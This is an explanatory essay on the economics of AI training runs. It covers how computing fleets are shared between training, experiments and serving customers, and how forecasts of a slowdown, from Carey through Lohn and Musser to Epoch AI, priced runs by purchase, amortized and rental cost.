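# Shared Computing Fleets and the Affordable Size of AI Training Runs

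## Training runs, computing fleets and the claim about hidden funding

A training run is the computation that turns a body of data into an AI model. The largest runs occupy many thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. They have grown so quickly that forecasters writing before and around 2022 expected the growth to stop soon because nobody would be able to pay for the next few steps, but developers kept paying. One explanation is that the forecasters priced each run as if a developer bought machines for it and never used them again. In practice, developers also use the same machines to run experiments and serve customers, and some owners rent out part of what they have. If those other uses cover some of the cost, a developer may be able to afford a run that looks unaffordable when priced alone.

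### What a run consumes

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure that uses them to predict the next piece of a text. The parameters start at more or less random values. For each batch of training data, the chips compute the model's predictions, measure the error, and shift every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Later stages of training use human ratings or problems with checkable answers instead of plain text, but they change the parameters in much the same way.

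The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform, mostly multiplications and additions. As a rule of thumb, training an ordinary language model takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or a piece of one), two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

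Developers pay for chips by time, not by operation, so cost estimates use chip-hours. One chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. Converting operations to chip-hours requires an assumption about speed. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the technical manual for the research organization Epoch AI's estimates of who uses how much computing power, gives the H100, an Nvidia chip that serves as the industry's yardstick, a rated maximum of 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Real runs are far slower because many use 16-bit numbers, which halve the chip's speed, and because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from one another. If each H100 delivers 400 trillion useful operations a second, one chip-hour yields 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations, and the run above takes 25 million chip-hours, or about 65 days on 16,000 chips. That number of chips is realistic, since Meta trained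 Llama 3 405B, its largest model of 2024, on 16,000 H100s.

The final training run is the one that produces the released version of a model. Researchers use a lot of computing before it, training smaller models to compare designs, data mixtures and settings. Some runs fail, and some produce models that are never released. These earlier runs are experiments in a broad sense, and they matter here because the forecasts were about the largest single run, while a developer's computing bill covers all the runs.

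Inference means running a model after training. The parameters no longer change, and producing a token takes only about a third as many operations as training on one. But customers request an enormous number of tokens. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, serves around a billion people. Customers pay for answers at about the time they receive them, while a training run brings in no revenue until someone uses the resulting model.

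### Clusters, fleets and H100-equivalents

A cluster is a group of chips connected by a network fast enough for all of them to work on one job. A large training run needs a fast network because the chips have to repeatedly combine their corrections to the parameters, and one slow link can hold up thousands of chips. A fleet is all the chips a developer owns or rents at one time, across all its clusters and purposes.

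Meta in 2024 illustrates how much smaller a training run can be than a company's computing fleet. The Llama 3 run used 16,000 H100s. Meta had also announced two clusters of 24,000 H100s each, and late in the year it built one of 100,000 to train its next models. Epoch AI estimates that even this largest cluster was only about 15% of Meta's AI computing at the time. Meta used much of the rest to select posts and advertisements for people on Facebook and Instagram.

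Fleets contain chips of different makes and ages, so adding up their computing power requires a common unit, usually the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. For chips that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, the comparison uses 16-bit speeds. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

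The H100-equivalent measures theoretical arithmetic speed and leaves out memory and networking, so two fleets with the same total may differ greatly in how well they can train a large model. Training, high-volume inference and always-on agents need different chips, networks and response times, as OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (2026). OpenAI designed its first chip, Jalapeño, for inference. A fleet's total in H100-equivalents is therefore an upper limit on what a developer could switch to training, perhaps well above the amount actually available.

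### Who rents and who owns

OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rent nearly all their chips, while Google and Meta mostly own theirs. The table shows estimates for the end of 2025 from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), each with the range that Epoch AI considers 90% likely to contain the true figure.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range | Where the chips come from |
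|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented, chiefly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | A share of Google's own fleet |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rented, in 2025 mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | A share of Meta's own fleet, perhaps with some rented capacity |
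| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Mostly its parent company's data centers in Memphis |

The rows for Google and Meta cover only the companies' AI laboratories. Google as a whole owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 3.4 million were running. About half of Google's AI computing serves its cloud business, which rents chips to outsiders and runs Google's own models for business customers. Epoch AI puts DeepMind's share of the running fleet at 46%, but it acknowledges that much of this is guesswork, and anything from a third to two thirds would fit the evidence. The estimate for Meta's laboratory is at least as uncertain.

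OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing on a less casual basis than the word "renting" may suggest. OpenAI reportedly gets most of its computing through contracts that run for years, so the chips stay in its fleet much as purchased ones would, and it has to keep paying for them. In November 2026 the cloud company TensorWave agreed to supply it with 457 megawatts of capacity on AMD chips over six years, as Dina reported in *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (2026). Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing describes a program called Anthropic Direct, which amounts to setting up data centers of its own. But Anthropic will still lease the computing from outside partners, who will provide the sites and the power and manage the buildings, according to Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

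The division between owners and tenants is also less clear than it appears in the table. SpaceX, the parent of SpaceXAI, rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. Google rents chips to Anthropic, whose models compete with Google's. The same chips can therefore train one company's models this year and another's the next, which is part of why the cost of a run is hard to determine.

OpenAI is the best example of how fast computing fleets have grown because it has published its capacity in electrical terms. Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, gave year-end figures of 0.2 gigawatts for 2023, 0.6 for 2024 and about 1.9 for 2025. The last is enough power for roughly 1.5 million American homes. Computing power grew faster than electricity use because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. Epoch AI estimates that it rose 17-fold in those two years,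 from about 103,000 H100-equivalents to 1.74 million. A separate calculation, based on the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025, gives a similar figure of 1.64 million.

The earlier example, a run of 25 million chip-hours, would take 1.74 million H100s about 14 hours. OpenAI could not finish it that quickly, because its chips are in many places, belong to several providers, and are mostly used for other work. But the comparison shows why someone might doubt that the price of a run alone is a good guide to whether OpenAI can afford it.

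### The claim and its two halves

The strongest form of the claim is that a developer with customers needs a large fleet whether or not it starts another big run. Because the chips last for years and a run takes months, the run has to cover only the costs it adds, which may be far less than the price of the cluster it uses. Customers also pay more for answers than the answers cost to produce, and the developer can spend the difference on training. On this view, a forecaster who compares the standalone price of a run with what a company or investor would spend on a single project misses both sources of support and will put the limit on run size much too low.

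Sharing a cluster can lower the cost charged to a training run. Suppose, using invented numbers and ignoring electricity, that a cluster costs $2 billion and lasts five years, and that a run occupies it for three months. If the developer has no other use for the cluster and cannot resell it, the run costs $2 billion. If other work fills the remaining 57 months, the run's share by time is a twentieth, or $100 million.

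If the developer has $200 million from investors to spend on training, and its customers bring in $300 million more than it costs to serve them, it can spend $500 million on training. Its training budget has grown, while the price of a chip-hour has stayed the same.

Either effect can occur without the other. Experiments could fill those 57 months and lower the cost of the training run without bringing in any money. Customers could use separate chips, and their $300 million would still add to the budget. Only the lower cost depends on shared machines, because the larger budget comes from having a profitable product, which is a different reason for a forecast to go wrong.

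The largest training run a developer can afford, in operations, is the money available for it divided by the cost charged per operation. A developer can therefore afford a larger run if that cost falls or if customer profits add to the budget, but it is easy to count the same dollar in both places. If the run is charged less because customers' payments cover most of a cluster, those payments cannot also go into the training budget. The budget can include only the money left after customers have paid for their own share of the chips.

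OpenAI's account of its business is mostly about the budget. Friar describes a cycle in which computing power leads to better models, better models bring in more revenue, and revenue funds the next round of computing power. Annualized revenue rose from $2 billion in 2023 to over $20 billion in 2025, almost exactly in step with computing capacity in gigawatts. This fits the claim but is weak evidence for it, because revenue doesn't subtract the cost of serving customers.

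### Three objections

Rental prices already spread the cost of a chip over many users, because a cloud company expects to recover the purchase price over several years. An estimate based on rental rates therefore covers only the time a training run uses the chips. According to Epoch AI, the price of a one-year H100 rental fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 in 2024. At $2 an hour, the run of 25 million chip-hours costs $50 million, and the developer doesn't need a plan for the chips afterwards. If the forecasters used rental prices, there was much less hidden funding for them to miss.

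The cost of a training run also depends on what the chips would otherwise be doing. Using an idle chip for training costs almost nothing extra, but moving a chip from serving customers to training means giving up the money it earns. Friar calls computing power the scarcest resource in AI, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the price of a chip-hour rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Both suggest that chips are busy. But Friar also writes that capacity sometimes runs ahead of usage, so there is some slack at times, though this doesn't show how much of it a training run could use.

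The last objection is that final runs have stayed small compared with the fleets. Most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final runs, and Epoch AI found the same pattern at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. A developer in that position could have paid for a much bigger final run from its existing research budget by cutting back on experiments. If it chose not to, the price of the final run probably did not limit the run's size, and help with that price would explain rather little about why runs kept growing.

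## How forecasts of a slowdown priced a training run

Forecasters could have overlooked shared chips in the price they put on a training run or in the budget they compared it with. In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) show enough of their arithmetic for readers to check both. They wrote the report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research center at Georgetown University, to find out how long the largest AI models could keep using more computing power.

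### The CSET calculation

Lohn and Musser started from a 2018 OpenAI analysis, also called *AI and Compute*. It found that the computing used in the largest AI projects had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is more than a tenfold increase each year. Lohn and Musser extended that trend into the future and estimated how much training runs along it would cost.

They measured computing in petaFLOPS-days. One petaFLOPS-day is the work a machine does in a day at 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. Customers could rent the TPU v3, an AI chip designed by Google, on Google's cloud service. At its advertised top speed of about 420 trillion operations a second, a petaFLOPS-day took about 57 hours and cost about $450, or just under $8 an hour. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had taken about 3,640 petaFLOPS-days, so it would have cost $1.65 million at that rate.

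GPT-3 used less compute than the trend line implied for its date. A model on the line would have taken 20,000 petaFLOPS-days and cost $9.4 million. By the end of 2021 the line had reached just over a million petaFLOPS-days, and a run of that size would have cost more than $450 million.

If the price of computing stays the same, the cost of a run also doubles every 3.4 months. The trend therefore reaches a cost C about 3.4 × log₂(C / $450 million) months after the end of 2021. Lohn and Musser put the cost of finding the Higgs boson at $13.25 billion, which is 29 times $450 million. The trend reaches that cost after 4.9 doublings, or nearly 17 months. Their other thresholds also came from public projects and the size of the economy.

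| Threshold | Amount | When one run passes it |
|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
| Search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| A year of the Apollo program, as the same share of today's GDP | about $450 billion | October 2024 |
| US GDP | about $25 trillion | June 2026 |

Lohn and Musser then assume that chips get cheaper. If a dollar buys twice as much computing every four years, the last date moves to November 2026, five months later than at constant prices. If it buys twice as much every two years, the date moves to May 2027, a delay of eleven months. The delays are short because runs on this trend grow much faster than chips improve. Halving the price of computing every four years lengthens the doubling time of a run's cost from 3.4 months to only about 3.7, and halving it every two years lengthens it to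 about 4. The same fast growth limits the effect of other price corrections, and even a one-time tenfold cut would delay the last date by less than a year.

They concluded that the 3.4-month doubling would break within two or three years, and that it might have broken already. They did not predict that runs would stop growing. A model with a hundred times GPT-3's parameters, their stand-in for GPT-4, would need at least 450,000 petaFLOPS-days and cost about $200 million. One with 100 trillion parameters would cost over $2 billion, which they thought a national government could pay. Developers could therefore fall short of the 3.4-month doubling and still train far larger models than before.

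The slowdown that Lohn and Musser thought they could already see had little to do with money. Nvidia researchers had estimated that training a trillion-parameter model would take 42,000 petaFLOPS-days, which comes to $19.2 million at the CSET price. Even if someone had released the model in October 2021, it would have been a year behind the trend. That cost is unlikely to have stopped a company the size of Nvidia or Google. Lohn and Musser thought that traffic between processors was arguably the main obstacle to larger models.

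### What the brief assumed about sharing

Lohn and Musser priced the run at cloud rates rather than at the cost of buying a cluster, because a cloud company shares staff, buildings and cooling among many projects and includes those costs in its rates. In an endnote, they wrote that buying the chips might save some money, but that cloud companies worked on fairly narrow margins and most major AI projects had rented anyway.

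It is doubtful that margins are narrow, at least for short rentals. *Scaling AI* (Lohn 2023), a follow-up for CSET, gives two Amazon prices for eight A100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip before the H100. Customers paid $32.77 an hour without a commitment and $11.57 an hour with a three-year commitment. Amazon would be unlikely to accept 35% of the full price if the full price were close to its costs. Part of the difference presumably pays for hours when nobody rents the machine. A developer with enough work to keep the chips busy for three years doesn't need to pay for those idle hours.

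Lohn and Musser knew about these discounts but left them out because they reasoned that a developer gains more by spreading a run over more chips than by running it for longer, so a long commitment might not help. That argument is sound if the developer has no other use for the chips. But a developer with experiments to do and customers to serve can sign for three years, train for three months, and use the chips for other work in the remaining 33. Leaving out the discounts is the clearest case of Lohn and Musser pricing a run as if the chips had no other use, and it overstates the cost nearly threefold if Amazon's discount is typical.

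Another simplification made the price too low by about as much. Lohn and Musser calculated the $450 as if chips always ran at their advertised speed, though they write that 30% to 50% of that speed is about the most a developer can expect in practice. At those speeds, a petaFLOPS-day costs $900 to $1,500. They thought GPT-3 was more likely to have cost $4.6 million than their own estimate of $1.65 million, and said they had deliberately kept their figures low to avoid exaggerating the coming slowdown. With a long-term discount like Amazon's, $900 to $1,500 falls to roughly $320 to $530. The original $450 is within that range, so it was a reasonable price for a developer with a long contract and a full schedule, though they reached it from different assumptions.

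Lohn and Musser also checked whether enough chips would exist. They estimated that about 35 million AI accelerators, meaning chips suited to AI work, reached data centers each year and lasted three years. If the trend continued, by December 2025 a single run would need all of these chips for three years. If they had undercounted the chips tenfold, the date would be only a year later. They acknowledged that many of the accelerators suited inference better than training, so the count probably overstated what a run could use. The calculation also leaves no chips for customers or for anybody else's research. Someone who believes in shared fleets would assume fewer chips were available for training, since a shared fleet has to keep serving its customers during the run.

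The rest of the calculation mostly leaves out inference. They described it as a much simpler job that usually needs fewer accelerators, or low-power ones. In an endnote they added that inference can use more computing than training in the long run, and cited Nvidia's claim that it made up as much as 80% to 90% of the computing in AI applications. They took this as a further reason to expect a slowdown, because serving customers adds to the cost of a model and takes chips away from training. In the shared-fleet argument, the same fact supports the opposite conclusion, because customers who use most of the chips may also pay for most of them.

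Lohn and Musser also write in the brief that where AI needs extreme amounts of computing, "that investment can be shared." They meant that a developer can train one general model at great expense and then adapt it cheaply to many particular uses, a process called fine-tuning. Their example was OpenAI, which seemed to have turned from building a bigger model to making products out of GPT-3, such as the programming tool Codex. These uses share a finished model rather than a computing fleet, so the cost of training stays the same. Selling such products could enlarge a developer's budget, but Lohn and Musser did not count that income in what a developer could spend.

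In their budget estimates, the forecasters treated the training run as a standalone purchase. They compared its cost with that of publicly funded scientific projects that had no customers, and then with the size of the whole economy. They did not consider how much a company could pay from its revenue, or how much of its computing bill customers would cover.

### What other forecasters charged, and to whom

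*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) had responded to the same OpenAI analysis three and a half years earlier, using a lower price. Its example was AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Carey used two methods to estimate its cost at about $10 million, including the experiments before the final run.

Carey estimated the cost in two ways. The first started with the hardware. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, had said that the system trained on machines costing as much as $35 million, which other DeepMind projects also used. Carey subtracted a share for those projects, added costs such as electricity, and arrived at $10 million to $30 million. The second started with Google's cloud price of $6.50 an hour, at which the final run would have cost $35 million. But DeepMind belongs to Google, and Carey thought Google's own cost was probably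 a tenth of what it charged the public. That gives around $3 million for the final run, or $3 million to $10 million including the experiments.

So Carey allowed for shared hardware from the beginning. The factor of ten is hard to reconcile with Lohn and Musser's narrow margins, though both concern Google's chips. Carey gives no source for the factor, and it would help only a company that owns its chips. A developer renting from Google would still have paid close to the CSET price.

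In Carey's calculation, computing per experiment grew tenfold in about a year, while the price of computing fell tenfold in four to twelve years, so the cost of the largest experiment rose tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey assumed that a company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, about what Amazon or Google then spent on all research and development in a year. The assumed limit for the US government was $200 billion, or 1% of GDP. Starting from $10 million, the cost would reach the company's limit in roughly 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government's in five to six. Special-purpose hardware that made computing another thousand times cheaper would add three or four years. Overall, the trend could last 3.5 to 10 years, ending between 2022 and 2028.

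Several later writers took their limit on growth from Carey. Garfinkel (2018), in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, argued that OpenAI's trend might be bad news for AI progress. If researchers had been using far more computing than people realized, each unit had achieved less than they thought, and growth in computing would be harder to sustain. Garfinkel cited Carey for the claim that this growth would meet physical and financial limits within the decade, but did not estimate the price of a run or propose a budget.

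In her 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, Ajeya Cotra instead tried to estimate when somebody could afford to train an AI system powerful enough to transform the economy. Her model counts the cost of training one system, which its owner can then run in many copies, as she explained in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview on the podcast AXRP. She priced computation in dollars per operation, assuming that chips reach about a third of their rated speed.

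According to *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*, which compares Cotra's inputs with other people's, Cotra estimated what companies would spend on a whole project and then what part of that would go to computing for the final run. She expected the largest run to cost $1 billion in 2025 and spending to double every two years until 2040, which would bring it to about $180 billion. Growth would slow only after that, with spending capped at 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

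Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI and computing, also used rental prices. In *Transformative AI and Compute*, Heim (2021) suggested cloud prices as a stand-in for the cost of hardware, energy and some engineering time, and noted that they include the provider's profit. Heim called the growth in spending unsustainable but thought spending could still rise a long way, perhaps to 1% of US GDP, and repeated Carey's range of dates. Two years later, Heim warned that the hardware cost of training one leading model could in theory exceed US GDP around the mid-2030s (Fortune, 2024). That is nearly a decade after Lohn and Musser's date for the same threshold.

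Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), by Ben Cottier, again shows the gap between the cost of renting hardware and owning it. Cottier estimated costs from hardware prices, and his figures were often about a tenth of those Heim had calculated from cloud prices in 2022. The most expensive run on Cottier's list was Minerva, a Google model for mathematics, at $3.27 million. If costs kept roughly tripling each year, as they had historically, the cost of the largest run would pass $233 billion, about 1% of US GDP, in 2032. Cottier's own best guess allowed for slower growth in spending.

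In the follow-up of December 2023, Lohn stopped projecting dates. He took OpenAI's figure of $100 million for GPT-4 and calculated that it would buy 24.4 million chip-hours at Amazon's full price, or 69.1 million at the three-year price. He estimated that a future model with a trillion parameters and a matching amount of data would cost about $650 million, or about a third of that under long contracts, a discount he and Musser had previously set aside. He set no ceiling on spending, and argued that growth was already slowing because each increase in computing brought a smaller improvement.

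Lohn also gave inference a larger role, but still treated it as a cost. If developers scale up parameters and data together, spending a hundred times as much on training produces a model that costs ten times as much to run, which is a reason to keep models small. He first estimated that GPT-4 cost $0.24 per thousand tokens to run, twice the $0.12 that OpenAI charged. After allowing for a smaller model and less precise arithmetic, he got about $0.04, which meant customers were paying three times what it cost to serve them. Lohn did not consider that this difference could have paid for training.

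| Forecast | Price charged to the run | Who pays, and how much at most | When the limit comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carey, 2018 | Google's internal cost, with an allowance for shared hardware | A company, $20 billion; the US government, $200 billion | 2022–2028 |
| Garfinkel, 2018 | None | None | Within the decade, citing Carey |
| Cotra, 2020 | Dollars per operation | A company or government, 1% of the largest economy's GDP | No sudden stop; slower growth after 2040 |
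| Heim, 2021 | Cloud rent, with the provider's profit | A national-scale project, 1% of US GDP | Carey's range |
| Lohn and Musser, 2022 | Google's cloud rent, at full chip speed | No particular payer; public projects and GDP for comparison | By 2024, if not already |
| Cottier, 2023 | Hardware prices | 1% of US GDP, $233 billion | 2032 if past growth continues |
| Lohn, 2023 | Amazon's cloud rent, with and without a three-year contract | Developers, no ceiling | No date; growth already slowing |

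In its plainest form, the claim that forecasters priced runs as stand-alone purchases is wrong about the best-documented forecasts. None of these forecasters charged a run the full price of a cluster and then treated the machines as worthless. Carey explicitly divided the cost among projects. Heim, Lohn and Musser used rental prices, which spread the cost among a cloud company's customers. Cotra priced individual operations, and Cottier's $3.27 million for Minerva is presumably only part of what the machines cost to buy.

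The same point applies less strongly to Lohn and Musser. They used a short-term price that a developer with other work could have avoided, though their optimism about chip speed offset this. They also left revenue from customers out of the budget, which matters more, and Carey partly shares this problem. Companies fund research from sales, but Carey took the research budgets of 2017 as the limit and did not let them grow with the revenue that larger models might bring in. Carey did consider an AI boom large enough to justify the spending, but only as an extreme case that could keep the trend going for more than about a decade.

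### Who had already raised the point about sharing

Carey's allowance for other DeepMind projects dates from July 2018, before the forecasts it is supposed to correct. *On AI and Compute*, a forum post from March 2019, estimates how much sharing hardware between projects lowers the cost of a run. It considers a run of about 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times as many as AlphaGo Zero used, which its author thought might match the computing a human brain does in 18 years. A footnote prices such a run at about $700 million in late 2019, or $2 billion to $3 billion "if hardware costs weren't spread across multiple projects."

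Both prices seem to come from Carey's numbers. Multiplying AlphaGo Zero's $10 million by a hundred, then adjusting for two years of prices that halve every four years, gives $0.7 billion. The same steps turn the $35 million of hardware into $2.5 billion. Sharing therefore lowers the price by a factor of three and a half, which comes entirely from Carey's rough guess about how much of DeepMind's hardware to charge to AlphaGo Zero. The post compares the lower price with Google's research budget of over $20 billion and calls the run feasible. This is a short version of the shared-fleet criticism, nearly three years before the CSET brief, but it covers only hardware shared among research projects, not hardware shared with paying customers.

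*Slowdown After 2028*, a later paper, predicts that funding cannot sustain the growth in training beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. Its limit on spending therefore depends on what AI earns from customers, which Lohn and Musser had left out. It still forecasts a slowdown, so counting this income does not by itself remove the limit.

Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, accepts that a cluster has more than one use and uses this to argue that rental prices make training look too cheap. Before a leading developer can rent the world's largest cluster for two or three months, somebody has to pay to build all of it. The other uses may repay most of that money later, but they don't reduce the amount that the developer, or a cloud company on its behalf, must raise at the start.

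## Three prices for the same run, and how to divide a shared cost

Suppose a developer needs 40,000 chips for 100 days. It can buy them, rent them, or take them from a fleet it already has. Each option has a customary way of pricing the run, and the resulting prices can differ by a factor of ten or twenty. The size of the error forecasters made by ignoring shared fleets therefore depends largely on which price they started from.

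### Buying, using up and renting

The purchase cost is what the developer pays for the whole cluster:

purchase cost = number of chips × installed price per chip

The installed price includes each chip's share of the servers and the network. At $40,000 per chip, an invented but realistic price, the cluster costs $1.6 billion. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) uses the same price per chip for an H100 bought in late 2023. The formula doesn't include the length of the run, so a one-day run would cost as much as a 100-day run.

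The amortized cost is the part of that price that the run uses up, plus electricity:

amortized cost = purchase cost × (length of run ÷ useful life) + energy cost

If the chips last three years, 100 days is 9.1% of their life, and the run's share of the hardware cost is $146 million. The run takes 96 million chip-hours. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, implies about 1.26 kilowatt-hours per H100-hour, including cooling. At 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, the price in Epoch AI's model of a typical US data center, electricity adds about $10 million.

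The rental price is simpler:

rental price = chip-hours × hourly price per chip

At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs $192 million, and the cloud provider pays for the electricity. Some real runs have been larger. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour.

The amortized cost is the only one of the three that depends on how long chips stay useful. For the invented run it varies almost threefold:

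| Useful life | Share of life used | Hardware | Hardware and energy | The same, with a 10% return on capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 13.7% | $219 million | $229 million | $263 million |
| Three years | 9.1% | $146 million | $156 million | $186 million |
| Six years | 4.6% | $73 million | $83 million | $111 million |

The last column accounts for the return that money spent on chips could have earned elsewhere. It multiplies the purchase cost by i ÷ (1 − (1 + i)⁻ⁿ), where i is the annual return and n is the chips' useful life in years, instead of dividing the cost by n. The result is the yearly payment that would pay off a loan for the chips. With a three-year life, the run then costs $1.94 per chip-hour, almost the same as renting.

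Epoch AI's data center model uses the same method. A one-gigawatt site costs about $38 billion to build, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and its annual cost in the model is $8.5 billion. The annual cost would be about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasted only three years, and $7 billion if it lasted seven.

Amortization also assumes that the chips will have other work, so a low amortized cost depends partly on a prediction of demand from other users. In Epoch AI's 2023 version of the formula, the useful life is the number of hours a chip actually works before its owner replaces it. If chips stand idle 30% of the time, each working hour accounts for 1.43 times as much of the price, and on a six-year life the hardware for the invented run costs $104 million instead of $73 million.

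### The historical record

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, applied all three conventions to leading models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023. They included a model if, when it came out, it was among the ten that had used the most computing.

They did not assume a fixed useful life. Instead, they reasoned that a chip loses value because newer chips do more computing per dollar. That improvement had averaged 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, so a chip would be worth 72% of its original price after one year and 52% after two. The hardware cost of a run is the value its chips lose while the run lasts:

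value at start = installed price × 10^(−0.14 × years since the chip became available)

hardware cost = value at start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.322

A year has 8,760 hours. Multiplying the yearly improvement of 0.14 by the natural logarithm of 10 gives 0.322, the yearly rate at which chips lose value. The hypothetical run would use up $141 million of hardware on brand-new chips, close to the answer for a three-year life, and $102 million on chips that had been available for a year.

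The depreciation rate has a fairly small effect on the estimated cost. When Cottier and colleagues tried 0.10 and 0.18 instead of 0.14, their estimates fell by 15% or rose by 10% on average. Faster depreciation makes a chip lose a larger fraction of its value during the run, but it also makes the chip worth less when the run starts.

A more serious weakness is that nobody pays for the value the chips lose before the run. This is reasonable if the chips were doing other work then, but not if the developer had just bought them. Cottier and colleagues list the A100 at $15,000 in 2020 and $12,500 in 2022, a fall of 17%, whereas their formula implies a fall of 48%.

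To get the installed cost of a chip, Cottier and colleagues multiplied its price by about 1.64 for the rest of the server and by another 1.23 for the network between servers. The first factor is the average for three Nvidia chips, including the A100 at 1.66. The second follows from assuming that networking makes up 19% of a cluster's price. An A100 therefore costs about $30,600 installed. Google does not sell its TPUs, so they put the cost of each at around $5,000, between their estimate of its manufacturing cost and the price of a comparable Nvidia chip.

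To estimate the energy cost, they multiplied the servers' rated power by the fraction that servers draw in practice (75% with Nvidia chips, 43% with TPUs) and added 10% to 25% for cooling and power distribution. They then multiplied the result by the running time and the industrial price of electricity. On average, energy made up only 9% of the amortized cost, compared with 44% for chips, 29% for other server parts, and 17% for the network.

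For GPT-4 they estimated a purchase cost of $800 million and an amortized cost of $40 million. Depreciation explains most of the amortized cost. OpenAI finished training in August 2022, about two years after the A100 came out. If the run lasted three months, the chips were worth about 57% of their original price when it began and lost about 8% of that value during the run. That loss is about $37 million, and energy accounts for most of the remaining $3 million.

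Rental prices give a third figure. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, put GPT-4's training run at $78 million, according to Smart AI Trends (2026). That is about twice the amortized cost, and Cottier and colleagues found the same ratio on average across their models.

Gemini Ultra, Google's largest model of 2023, is far from that average. Its amortized cost is $30 million, while LLM Inference Anatomy's *Cost Stack* lists about $191 million. The higher figure appears to be a rental estimate. Most of this sixfold difference is probably because Google's chips cost the company far less than outsiders pay to use them. Carey had guessed at a tenfold difference for AlphaGo Zero.

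Cottier and colleagues could check their estimates against real spending in only two cases. The final run for BLOOM, an open model from an international research project, seems to have cost about $1.2 million. Their amortized estimate was $0.8 million and their rental estimate $2 million. For OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3, the cost inferred from the team's logbook was $1.98 million, compared with an amortized estimate of $0.7 million and a rental estimate of $1.5 million. The amortized estimate was too low both times. Two small runs from 2022 are weak evidence, but they suggest that the real gap between renting and owning may be narrower than twofold. Cottier and colleagues also thought that an individual amortized estimate for a model trained on Nvidia chips could be off by a factor of three or four.

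They also estimated the full cost of developing a model, including experiments, failed runs and staff. By their estimate, total computing was 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, with a median of 2.2. For GPT-4, this raises the hardware cost from about $40 million to $90 million. Research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the total cost of the four models they examined.

The choice of convention hardly affects the growth rate. Amortized costs grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9, while purchase costs and rental prices each grew 2.5-fold. A forecaster who used the wrong convention could therefore still project the growth rate correctly and be wrong only about the level of costs. Leaving out models trained on TPUs raises the growth in amortized costs to about threefold a year.

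If its cost grows 2.4-fold a year, the largest run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released in July 2025, cost $490 million, compared with the roughly $310 million that the trend implies for that month. A year later, the trend had reached about $740 million, but Poleg, who tracks Epoch AI's data, still put the most expensive known run at roughly ten times GPT-4's cost. The data cover only some models, so a more expensive run may be missing.

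Grok 4 is also the best evidence that the twofold gap between rental and amortized cost is not permanent. Epoch AI calculated Grok 4's cost in two ways, first as 246 million H100-hours at about $2 each and then as depreciation plus electricity, and got $490 million both times. By 2025, rents had fallen to about what an owner spent on depreciation and electricity.

### The argument for counting the whole cluster

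*Report on Frontier Model Training* argues that the purchase cost is the right one to use. It puts this cost at about half a billion dollars for GPT-4, compared with about $60 million to rent the hardware for the final run. The $60 million assumes a rate that customers get only by committing for several years. That is about as long as the chips last, so the commitment is closer to buying the chips than renting them. In a leaked forecast, OpenAI expected to spend $416 million on computing and data in 2022, the year it trained GPT-4, which seems to support the higher figure.

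The comparison with a mortgage is sound, but a developer with a mortgage can also keep using the chips after the run ends. The $416 million covered all of OpenAI's computing for a year, including experiments and other products, so it is a poor measure of the cost of one run. Purchase cost does measure how much somebody must raise or promise before training starts, which was also Aschenbrenner's concern.

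### How long chips keep their value

In late 2025, Michael Burry, an investor famous for predicting the 2008 housing crash, publicly accused large technology companies of overestimating the useful life of their chips, an input to the amortization formula. According to the National Law Review, he thought two to three years was realistic and estimated that the companies would understate their depreciation by more than $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. One critic told Fortune (2025) that the true economic life was closer to one or two years because Nvidia now releases new chips every year.

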